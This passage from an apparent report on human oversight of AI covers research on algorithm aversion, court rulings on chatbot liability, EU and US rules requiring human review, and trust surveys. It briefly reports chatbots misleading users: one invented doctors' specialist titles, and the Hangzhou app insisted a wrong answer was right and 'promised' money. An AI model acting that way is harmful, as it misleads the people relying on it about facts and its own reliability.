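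Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020), in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, replied that they had never claimed people always refuse AI. They see a human provider as one advantage that people weigh against others. In their experiment, the type of provider mattered most, accuracy slightly less and price much less. However, the accuracy on offer ranged only from 81% to 87%, and a wider range might have changed that order. Preferences also varied widely. The average penalty for an automated provider was about 30 points, with a standard deviation of 52, so a sizeable minority probably preferred the automated provider.

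The two teams agree that patients will give up a human provider for a visible gain in accuracy, but the gain has to be larger than they would require to switch from one doctor to another. A doctor's involvement removes this resistance, and it did so in the experiment even though participants had no evidence that the doctor would catch the AI's mistakes.

### Moral decisions

Accuracy is less persuasive when people disagree about the right answer. *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) reports nine studies on choices in driving, law, medicine and war. Participants objected to machines making these choices, even when the outcome was good, partly because they thought machines could not fully think or feel. Machines were more acceptable when they only gave advice, but the objection was hard to remove completely.

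Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) found that people expect an algorithm to maximise some measured result, and that they dislike this way of making moral trade-offs even when a human employee uses it. A hospital that lets an AI system rank patients for a scarce treatment may therefore face objections however accurate the system is, though such objections will seldom arise over the shop's $20 refunds.

### Which findings hold up

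The effects of seeing errors and of being able to adjust forecasts have the firmest support. Dietvorst and colleagues found each effect in two tasks. They repeated one of the experiments on seeing errors with more than twice as many people, and found the effect of adjusting forecasts both in a laboratory and online. The evidence has gone against the idea that people dislike algorithms in general. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), participants evaluated answers to objective and subjective economic questions, with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers. Antoniou preregistered the experiment, recording the plan in advance, and so could not choose the analysis to suit the results.

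Rating an answer is easier than letting a system act on it, though, and most of the older experiments also differ from the way companies use AI in 2026. A forecasting formula produces one number with a known average error, while an AI agent may take dozens of steps and fail at any of them in a way its owner has never seen. The forecasting experiments can't show whether people will want more control over such an agent than over a formula, or will get used to it quickly because it explains itself in fluent prose.

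Newer evidence from medicine suggests that experts can also trust AI too much. Digital Health Insights (2026) describes a July 2026 study in which doctors trusted an AI system's classification of patients over their own evidence in two experiments. In one of them, the treatment had no effect. Like the national security professionals who ignored good advice, these doctors had the final say but did not use the AI well, because they accepted its bad advice.

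### Bias or reasonable caution

According to Antoniou, people may be averse to an algorithm because they believe it is less able than a person, or because they dislike choosing it whatever its ability. Better information can correct a mistaken belief but may do little to change a dislike.

There is good evidence of bias. In the 2015 experiments, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human still bet on the human. In the 2016 experiments, people valued a trivial right to adjust nearly as much as a substantial one, which makes little sense if they wanted it to correct errors. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge (2021), in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found that people resist medical AI both because they find algorithms hard to understand and because they overestimate how well they understand a doctor's decisions.

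However, information about a system's performance does not reliably remove the bias. The participants in the 2015 study turned away from the model because they had seen its record, and most of those who also saw the human's record had seen the model do better. But patients moved towards a more accurate AI when they read a simple comparison of accuracy rates. The form of the information may explain the difference, since individual mistakes are more vivid than an average. A company that circulates every error its agent makes, but never counts its employees' errors, will probably make its staff more averse to the agent than its record justifies.

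Wanting control may be reasonable because companies face risks that the laboratory experiments left out. Participants in the 2016 experiments knew the model's average error and could lose at most a small bonus. A company buying an AI agent may not know how often the agent will fail on its own cases, and a rare failure could do far more harm than all the routine ones combined. The patient who feels like a special case has a similar point, because a system with good average results can still do poorly for unusual people.

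Participants in the 2015 experiments also rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes. That was true of the formula they were shown, and it is partly true of an agent. An employee who hears that she refunded the wrong customer will probably take more care next time, whereas an agent may repeat the error until someone changes its instructions. The shop can also discipline or dismiss an employee but not software, and legal responsibility still falls on a person or company. Accountability is a plausible reason for wanting a person involved, but the forecasting experiments did not vary it, so they cannot show how much it contributes.

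People's wish for control depends on the stakes and on how good the system is, which would be unlikely if it were only a bias. Castelo and colleagues report that people are less willing to rely on algorithms when the consequences are serious, and Pezzo and Beckstead's reanalysis shows that patients respond strongly to accuracy. The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* describes five studies in which people who were told they did not need medical care were less willing to follow that advice from an AI than from a human. That caution is sensible, because a false all-clear can leave a serious illness untreated, while a false alarm may lead only to a visit to the doctor.

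People seem to have sound reasons for wanting someone involved when a system's failures are unfamiliar or serious, but they seem to be poor judges of how much control they need and of what their interventions achieve. A company can check the effect of interventions by recording every override. Suppose the shop's employees overrule the agent on 100 of the week's 2,000 refunds, and later evidence shows that they corrected 40 errors and turned 60 correct decisions into wrong ones. The shop is then paying for overrides that make its refunds less accurate. If the employees had instead corrected 80 errors and introduced 20, they would probably have information about the claims that the agent lacks, and the shop should find out what it is.

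## Liability, regulation and contracts

A customer who loses money because of a shop's AI agent has to bring any claim against a company, not the agent. An AI system has no legal personality, as Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) explains, so it cannot sign a contract, owe a duty of care or pay damages. The claim is usually against the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, but it can also be against the provider, the company that supplies it.

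Many companies that deploy AI require a named employee to approve its output. The employee may catch some errors, and a record of the approval helps the company show that it took care. But the approval does not free the company from responsibility. Courts have also held companies responsible for chatbot answers that no employee saw.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case began on 11 November 2022, when Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario. Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are lower prices for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could claim the lower fare within 90 days of the date on the ticket. It also linked to a page with the opposite rule, under which the airline accepted no claims after the journey.

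Moffatt bought Air Canada flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for about C$1,640. An employee had said by telephone that the reduced fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule on late claims. Moffatt applied for the difference within a week, and the airline refused. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not refund the difference.

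In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The decision says the airline did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

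Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation, which meant showing that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was wrong or misleading, that it had been careless, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Air Canada pointed out that the correct rule was one click away. Rivers answered that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another, or to check one against the other. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

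The ruling has had more influence than its legal rank would suggest. It binds no other court, and Air Canada defended itself poorly, giving no information about the nature of its chatbot and relying on contract terms it never produced. An airline with records of careful testing might have defended itself better against the negligence claim. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step, since earlier cases had already dealt with companies' liability for automated tools that follow pre-programmed rules.

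### Court decisions in 2025 and 2026

A German appeal court heard a fuller version of Air Canada's defence in May 2026. Aesthetify sells cosmetic treatments. Its website chatbot told a user that the company's two managing directors, known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Neither had completed specialist training, and two other specialist titles the chatbot gave them do not exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW asked the Higher Regional Court of Hamm to forbid the claims under unfair competition law.

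Aesthetify argued that the chatbot generated its answers autonomously from statistical probabilities, with no human decision behind them. It also said that a contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on Aesthetify's own texts, which contained no such claims. The court replied that Aesthetify had chosen to run the chatbot and had enough control over it. The company had shown this control after the complaint, when it stopped the false answers with one extra instruction and a filter for the German word for "specialist". The court added that the company could reasonably have made the same change before launch.

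Finally, Aesthetify argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and check their answers. The court believed that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they think machines make fewer mistakes. It added that the company would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted such answers. Each new violation can now cost Aesthetify up to €250,000. However, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), the judgment was not final in June 2026 because the court had allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

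Other German courts have ruled against companies that run their own AI systems. A regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for the AI summaries that appear with its search results (LG München I, 2026). One summary had wrongly described a publishing house as running subscription scams, according to Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026). The court treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google could not use the legal protection that search engines have for other people's pages. A court in Hamburg held the operator of the Grok chatbot liable for a false statement that a German association received government funding, according to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026).

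A Chinese court reached a different result in January 2026. Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case* describes a user who asked a general-purpose AI app about university admissions and received a wrong campus address. The app insisted that it was right, "promised" ¥100,000 if it was wrong, and invited the user to sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. The user sued and lost. The court held that an AI system's promise does not express its provider's intention, and that a provider is liable for inaccurate answers only if it is at fault, for example by failing to warn users clearly or take reasonable technical measures.

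The Chinese and German results may differ partly because the chatbots had different purposes. Aesthetify's chatbot answered potential customers' questions about the company's own doctors, and the company knew the correct answers. The Hangzhou provider's app answered questions on any subject, and the provider had no special knowledge of the campus. The shop's refund agent is much closer to Aesthetify's chatbot, so the shop should expect to be held responsible for what its agent tells customers about refunds.

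DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) found no American court decision in a similar case as of June 2026. In California, *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in effect since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Defendants can still dispute that the AI caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or point to other people's share of the fault.

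In the most important American case, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a provider of software for screening job applicants, rather than the employers that used it. Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, had applied for more than 100 jobs at those companies. Every application failed, often within minutes and frequently before anyone at the employer had opened it. Federal law against job discrimination covers "any agent" of an employer, which here means someone who acts on the employer's behalf. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let part of the case proceed on that basis, reasoning that the software took part in decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

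In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed a nationwide group claim for age discrimination against Workday, which disclosed that its software had processed about 1.1 billion applications in the period concerned. In June 2026 she rejected most of Workday's objections to the latest version of the complaint (Fellows, 2026, *The Workday AI litigation moves forward*). No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated. Chang (2026) argues in *Algorithm as Agent* that Workday can be the employers' agent even though employers cannot inspect its rules, because they keep the right to override its results, audit it, switch features off or end the contract.

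Employers could not rely on a ruling against Workday to protect them. Fellows expects employers to remain targets of such claims because they still make most hiring decisions, and advises them to keep human review a meaningful part of the process.

### How review affects a company's liability

Neither the Canadian tribunal nor the court in Hamm required a person to read each answer before the customer saw it. Such a rule would defeat the purpose of a chatbot that replies at once, and a filter was enough to correct Aesthetify's chatbot. The rulings make the company bear losses that would otherwise fall on the customer. This increases L, the loss from a wrong output in the expected-cost rule, so review becomes worthwhile for more tasks.

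Human review can also serve as evidence, but its value depends on the claim. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada was careless, so proof of sensible checks could have helped the airline. Aesthetify faced an order to stop making false statements. Such an order does not depend on fault, so a reviewer would have helped only by preventing the statements. Even in negligence cases, nobody yet knows how much checking is enough. Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don't Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) lists open questions in English law, including what level of oversight is "reasonable" for a chatbot and when a failure to supervise AI becomes negligent.

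Records of hasty review could even harm the company. If the shop's logs show that an employee approved 400 refunds in ten minutes, a claimant's lawyer could use them to argue that the shop knew checks were necessary but did not carry them out.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Legislation can settle in advance some questions that courts would otherwise decide case by case. The main duties in the European Union's AI Act, a general law on AI that entered into force in August 2024, apply to high-risk systems. A system can qualify as high-risk if it performs a safety function in a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device or a lift. It can also qualify if its use is listed in the Act's third annex. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples from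 that list.

This legal category is narrower than the ordinary business meaning of high risk. An agent that emails a confidential price list to 50,000 customers could ruin a company, but sending emails is not a listed use, and neither is issuing refunds. The Act also exempts some systems within the listed areas if they only do a narrow or preparatory task, or improve work that a person has already finished, provided that they do not profile people. A company that leaves the real assessment to a person may therefore avoid the high-risk duties. Because the boundary is still uncertain, the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on it, which Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* discusses.

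Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. If a bank uses AI to score loan applicants, for example, the loan officer overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves strangely and interpret its scores correctly. The officer must also be able to disregard or reverse a score, stop the system safely, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

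Under Article 26, the bank, as deployer, must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and suspend use and inform the provider if it finds a serious risk. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make, or help make, decisions about them.

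Except for remote identification, these two articles do not require a person to approve each decision. The bank could let the system decide ordinary applications while an officer monitors it and can step in, an arrangement known as "human on the loop". The Act requires that the officer be able to intervene but does not specify how often the officer should check.

As of December 2026, however, neither article applies yet. Both were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay, and Parliament and Council adopted it in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force on 27 July. According to the regulation, technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were late, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

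| Duty under the AI Act | Original date | Date since the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI, and a duty to promote staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, though the staff duty is now weaker |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Human oversight and deployers' duties for listed high-risk uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
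| Human oversight and deployers' duties for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay may last longer for some systems. If a provider or deployer introduces a high-risk system before the new date, the Act will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could therefore not have to comply with Articles 14 and 26 for years. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

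### Data protection and product liability in the EU

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

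Article 22 of the GDPR restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing. This gives companies an incentive to add a reviewer, because a decision with real human involvement falls outside the article. To prevent companies from using a reviewer in name only, guidelines from European data protection authorities require someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further. It held that an automated credit score from the German agency SCHUFA was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it when deciding whether to lend. A loan officer who almost always follows the score may therefore not be enough to avoid the restriction.

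The EU's new Product Liability Directive mainly affects providers. It covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim compensation for a defective product without proving that its maker was careless, and courts may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof too difficult. A deployer that substantially modifies a system outside the original maker's control can become liable as its manufacturer.

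The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so Moffatt could not have used it to recover an airfare, and the shop's customers could not use it to claim a refused refund. A patient harmed by a faulty diagnostic system could use it, and the system could still count as defective even if a doctor was present.

### American rules that require a person

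The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, but some rules for particular sectors are stricter, and the clearest examples are in health insurance. Federal regulations require a doctor or other suitable health professional to review any refusal on grounds of medical necessity before a Medicare Advantage plan issues it. These are the private plans through which many older Americans receive their public health cover. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in effect since January 2025, similarly forbids health insurers to let an AI tool deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional may make those decisions.

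The federal rule applies only to refusals, so a plan can approve treatment automatically but needs a person to deny it. The shop could copy this by letting its agent pay valid-looking claims at once and send every proposed refusal to an employee. That would protect customers better than it protects the shop, which would still pay fraudulent claims that look genuine.

Rules on automated hiring vary. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers to have certain hiring tools independently audited for bias and to notify candidates, but the law does not require a human to make the decision. California's privacy regulations give businesses until 1 January 2027 to comply with new rules on automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and health care. People will be able to opt out of many such decisions, unless the business lets them appeal to a person who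 can overturn the result.

California's regulations apply only when technology replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. To stay outside them, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, considers it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Employers in California therefore have much the same incentive as lenders under the GDPR to use a competent reviewer with real authority, because only such a reviewer frees them from a set of legal duties.

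### Usage policies, contracts and insurance

Some companies must provide human review because their AI provider requires it, even where no law does. Salesforce, for example, requires a person to make final decisions with legal or similar consequences. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibited tailored legal or medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. They also prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as credit, employment, insurance and medicine without human review.

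Anthropic's September 2025 policy required a qualified professional to review output in high-risk fields, including law, health care, insurance and finance, before the customer's users received it or a decision became final. The requirement applied to consumer services but not to dealings between businesses. An insurer's tool for its own specialists could therefore be exempt, even though the rule covered the same model in a public app.

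A provider can suspend a customer who breaks a policy requiring human review, but it usually cannot see whether a lawyer or doctor read the output. The policy may be more useful to the provider after something goes wrong. If an applicant sues over a lender's automated refusals, the provider can point out that the lender broke the agreement by automating them.

The supply contract then determines how the two companies share the loss. Barnes Law recommends that the contract clearly define what the system is for, make realistic promises about its accuracy, set suitable requirements for human review and carefully limit liability. Suppose the shop pays $30,000 a year for its agent and the contract limits the provider's liability to one year's fees. If the agent sends $400,000 to the wrong customers and the shop cannot recover it, the shop bears at least $370,000 of the loss. Customers are not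 parties to that contract, so it does not stop them from claiming against the shop.

A human-review clause can make the shop's position worse. If the contract makes the shop responsible for checking every refund and the shop checks only those above $200, the provider may refuse to pay for errors in smaller refunds. A shop that wants to review only exceptions therefore needs a contract that allows it.

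Insurance covers only part of the remaining liability. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for use from January 2026 that exclude claims arising from generative AI from general business liability cover. A company whose insurer adopts them may need separate cover. Lloyd's of London launched one such product in May 2025 through a start-up called Armilla. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), it covers court claims by customers or others harmed by an underperforming AI product. Even an agent that works as well as its provider promised will make some mistakes, and the policy may not cover those.

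These private rules help explain why a buyer might pay for approvals that lose money under the simple expected-cost rule. The shop loses 72 cents on each check of a $20 refund, but the checks may keep it in compliance with its contract or insurance policy. A buyer can read both documents to see whether either requires the checks. If neither does, this reason for the checks does not apply.

### Who takes the blame

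Companies may also want a named reviewer so that they have someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, people often hold the nearest human operator responsible, even though the operator had little control over it. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her account, the operator bears the moral and legal consequences of the failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and the companies behind it.

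Elish draws on accidents that predate modern AI. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a light on the control panel led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. Early accounts nevertheless put much of the blame on them. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots lost control of the aircraft. They made serious errors, but automation had also left them with little practice flying by hand in such conditions.

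A later prosecution shows how unevenly blame can be assigned. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat behind the wheel. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver was partly at fault, having looked at a phone shortly before the crash. But federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety practices, and the company had assigned one person to watch a machine that rarely required intervention. The evidence on how well people do that job is mostly discouraging.

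The usual reply to Elish is that someone must be answerable, because otherwise the victim bears the loss and nobody has a reason to prevent another. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, welcome the Munich ruling against Google as the kind of accountability the public needs. Their argument is sound, but it supports holding the company answerable and gives no reason to blame an individual employee. In the chatbot cases, the company has paid or will pay. Air Canada had to pay, and nobody pursued the employee who spoke to Moffatt by telephone.

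Elish's warning therefore applies most strongly to discipline, criminal charges and the loss of a professional licence, which fall on individuals. An employer can reduce the danger by giving reviewers control that matches their responsibility. Article 26 of the AI Act takes a similar approach, though it does not apply yet.

Suppose the shop makes one employee approve all 2,000 refunds a week. In a 35-hour week without breaks, she has 63 seconds per claim to open the photograph, check the order and decide. If the shop disciplines her for approving a fraudulent claim, it punishes her for a workload her manager chose. Disciplining her would be fairer if she could slow the queue, reject any proposal without penalty, and see how often the agent had been wrong on similar claims.

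## How far the public and employees trust AI

A company that lets an AI system act for it needs customers who will deal with the system and employees who will use it properly. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the broadest surveys of how far both groups trust AI. A University of Melbourne team questioned 48,340 people online in 47 countries, about 1,000 in each, between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. The consulting firm KPMG helped pay for the study, but the team ran it independently.

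### Trust in 47 countries

The study defines trust much as Mayer and colleagues do, as a willingness to be vulnerable, in this case to an AI system. Participants rated, for example, how willing they were to rely on information from an AI system or share personal details with it, on a seven-point scale from "completely unwilling" to "completely willing". The study counts anyone who was at least "somewhat willing" as trusting AI.

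By this measure, 46% of people were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling and 19% were neither. Each person answered about one randomly assigned use of AI. Trust was highest for AI in healthcare, at 52%. It was between 42% and 45% for generative AI, AI in hiring and promotion, and AI in general.

Participants who answered about AI in healthcare read that doctors use the system to inform their decisions, and those who answered about hiring read that managers use it to inform theirs. They were therefore judging arrangements that already included a person, so the healthcare figure does not mean that half the public would accept treatment from an AI system acting alone.

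The study also found that more people used AI regularly (66%) than trusted it (46%), but "regularly" included people who used it only once every few months. Just 38% used it weekly or daily. More people thought AI systems gave accurate output and a helpful service (65%) than thought they were safe, secure and ethically sound (52%). Someone who trusts AI's ability but not its safety might ask a chatbot to summarise a contract but refuse to give it their medical records.

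Trust differed much more between countries than between uses. In emerging economies, 57% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies, and 80% used it regularly, compared with 58%. Trust ranged from 79% in Nigeria to 25% in Finland. Some of the gap between emerging and advanced economies may come from the samples, because people who answer online surveys in emerging economies tend to be younger, richer, more urban and better educated than the general population. In India, 87% of participants had a university degree. The gap remained when Gillespie and colleagues adjusted for age and education, but they did not report adjusting for income or for living in a city.

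### The fall in trust between 2022 and 2024

The Melbourne team surveyed 17 of these countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT, and repeated some of the questions two years later.

| Average across 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to rely on AI systems | 52% | 43% |
| See AI systems as trustworthy | 63% | 56% |
| Worried about AI | 49% | 62% |
| Employees who use AI at work | 54% | 67% |
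| Would trust AI more if certain assurances were in place | 72% | 80% |

The comparison leaves out people who answered about generative AI, because the 2022 survey did not ask about it. The fall in trust therefore does not come from adding a less trusted kind of AI to the survey, but ChatGPT may have changed what people had in mind when they answered about AI in general.

The percentages make the fall look larger than it is. Average willingness to rely on AI dropped from 4.3 to 4.0 on the seven-point scale, where 4 is neutral. Because so many people are near the middle, a small change in opinion moves many of them out of the "willing" group. Still, willingness fell in 12 of the 17 countries, and it fell most in Japan, from 43% to 21%.

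### What people say would raise their trust

In a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, large majorities said that each of eight assurances a company could offer would make them more willing to trust an AI system. Agreement was 84% for letting people correct, override or challenge the system's output, and the same for monitoring its accuracy, training the staff who use it, and laws on responsible use. It was 86% for a right to keep one's data out of the system and lowest, at 74%, for a check by an independent third party.

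These answers do not show that human review matters more to people than the other assurances. Participants did not have to choose among the eight, and many apparently agreed with all of them. Salesforce's 2024 customer survey, *State of the AI-Connected Customer*, shows how much the format of a question matters. In it, 71% of customers said it was important for a human to validate AI's output. But when customers picked from a list of factors that would increase their trust, transparency about how companies use AI came first with 42%, and no other factor, including human validation, got more than 35%.

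In the Melbourne study, employees also chose how people and AI should share managers' decisions about allocating work, hiring, promotions and pay rises.

| Most acceptable division | Share of employees |
|---|---|
| Humans 100% | 14% |
| Humans 75%, AI 25% | 45% |
| Humans 50%, AI 50% | 29% |
| Humans 25%, AI 75% | 10% |
| AI 100% | 2% |

Although 59% of respondents wanted people to keep most of the decision, 86% wanted AI to have at least some part in it. These shares are hard to turn into a workplace rule because a decision about one person's pay can't be split by percentage. An employee who chose "75% human" may have pictured a manager who approves every pay rise after reading the AI's recommendation (prior approval), or one who decides the difficult cases and leaves the routine ones to the AI (exception review). The survey cannot distinguish between the two.

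### What customers want, and what they already leave to AI

In the Salesforce survey, which covered 18 countries in July and August 2024, 72% of customers said it was important to know whether they were communicating with an AI agent. Fewer, 46%, said they would be more likely to use an agent if there were a clear path to a human.

Among business buyers, 56% wanted that path to a person, compared with 45% of consumers. Business buyers were also more willing to deal with an AI agent instead of a person if it meant faster service (46% compared with 30%). Wanting a person within reach is therefore compatible with wanting to use AI, and business buyers may be more willing to try an agent because they can call someone when it fails.

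For the online shop, a button that passes a refund claim to an employee would meet this wish at low cost, because employees would review only the claims of customers who press it. However, they would be more likely to catch a valid claim that the agent refused than an overpayment, because a customer who receives $80 too much has no reason to press the button.

Comfort also depended on the task. In the same survey, 40% of customers were comfortable with an AI agent scheduling their appointments, 26% with one giving medical advice, and 17% with one making financial decisions for them.

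Salesforce also reported that the share of customers who trust businesses to use AI ethically fell from 58% in 2023 to 42% in 2024. The Melbourne results also show a fall, but the size of the one Salesforce reported is doubtful. Over the same year, the share who felt that companies treated them as unique individuals rose from 39% to 73%. Opinions rarely move that far in a year, so Salesforce may have changed its sample or method between the two surveys.

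A more recent survey by the consulting firm EY, *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), covered 18,152 people in 23 markets. In the previous six months, 16% had used AI that acted on their behalf without human intervention. About one in ten had let an AI agent buy products for them, and 11% had let AI manage their finances and carry out banking tasks. People also said how they would want AI to handle ten everyday situations.

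| Situation | AI acts by itself | AI assists | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redeeming loyalty offers or discounts | 36% | 45% | 18% |
| Resolving a customer service or billing problem | 34% | 41% | 25% |
| Running a home security system | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Making investment decisions | 14% | 53% | 33% |

In all ten situations, more people wanted AI to assist them than wanted it to act by itself. Even for discounts, where the worst outcome is a missed saving, only about a third chose to let it act by itself. 57% of people hoped that organisations' use of AI would bring faster service, but only 25% hoped it would leave them fewer decisions to make.

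EY's customer service result concerns an AI assistant that contacts a company on the customer's behalf, so it may not apply to a refund agent that works for the shop. Someone who would gladly send an assistant to argue for a refund might still object when the shop's own agent refuses one.

Seven in ten people in EY's survey agreed that human oversight remains essential, and they must include some people who had let AI act alone or would like to. These people may want someone to supervise the whole system but not want to approve each purchase themselves.

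EY's annual survey found that reported use of AI rose between the 2025 and 2026 rounds. The share of people who had described symptoms to AI and asked what might be wrong grew from 19% to 26%, and the share who had used it for customer support grew from 31% to 39%. These figures are self-reported, although EY presents them as evidence of what people do rather than what they say. EY does not say in its account of the method whether both rounds covered the same markets, so a different mix of countries may explain part of the increase. EY published no matching comparison for trust, so the survey cannot show whether the decline that the Melbourne team found continued into 2026.

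### Developers as a test case

Software developers adopted AI earlier than most employees and used it more heavily, so their trust in it should have grown if using AI made people trust it. The question-and-answer site Stack Overflow surveys tens of thousands of developers every year.

The share of developers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). Part of the last increase may come from a change in the question, which from 2025 offered answers such as "weekly" and "monthly", as Our World in Data (2026) notes. Occasional users who might once have answered "no" could now choose "infrequently".

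The share of developers who trusted the accuracy of AI tools fell from 43% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, according to Tech.co's *Survey*. The share who actively distrusted it rose from 31% to 46%, according to Harme (2025), in *Developers adopt AI tools but trust issues persist, survey finds*. Stack Overflow has also published figures of 29% and 31% for trust in 2025, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. The most common complaint, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), was about answers that are "almost right". Such code looks plausible and runs, but developers lose time finding what is wrong with it.

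For 2026, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) announced that trust had jumped to 87% from 31% a year earlier. That comparison is misleading because the two surveys offered different answers. In 2025 developers chose between degrees of trust and distrust, while in 2026 they chose the situation in which they trust AI:

- 48% trust it when they can easily verify the output.
- 16% trust it for many tasks, but not for important work decisions.
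- Another 16% trust it only for low-risk tasks.
- 12% do not trust it for most tasks.
- Just under 7% trust it for many tasks, including important decisions.

The 87% is everyone except those who do not trust AI for most tasks, were unsure or do not use it. It includes developers who test every line before accepting it, who might have chosen "distrust" in 2025. The 2026 answers are more useful on their own. Nearly half of developers trust AI only if they can check its output, and very few trust it with important decisions.

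The share of developers with a favourable view of AI tools was 77% in 2023, 72% in 2024, 60% in 2025 and 62% in 2026. The decline seems to have stopped, but a two-point rise is too small to call a recovery. Among daily users the share was higher, at 71%, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Experience may improve opinions, or people who like AI may simply use it more.

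Developers' willingness to hand work over to AI has changed much faster. In the spring of 2025 and again in the summer of 2026, JetBrains, which makes programming tools, asked developers which tasks they would leave to AI. ITmedia's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」 75％が実感する“雇用の激変* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives the results.

| Task developers would leave to AI | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the main logic of an application | 18% | 50% |
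| Writing tests | 55% | 75% |
| Reorganising existing code | 38% | 60% |
| Reviewing code | 33% | 43% |

The smallest increase was in code review, the human-in-the-loop step of programming, in which a developer checks changes before they become part of the product. Developers have become much more willing to let AI write code than to let it decide whether code is good enough. This fits the Stack Overflow survey, in which a large group of developers trust what they can verify.

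Developers also use AI less where errors do immediate damage. In 2026, 67% of developers who used AI to write software used it to generate code in areas they knew well, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or repair systems that customers were already using.

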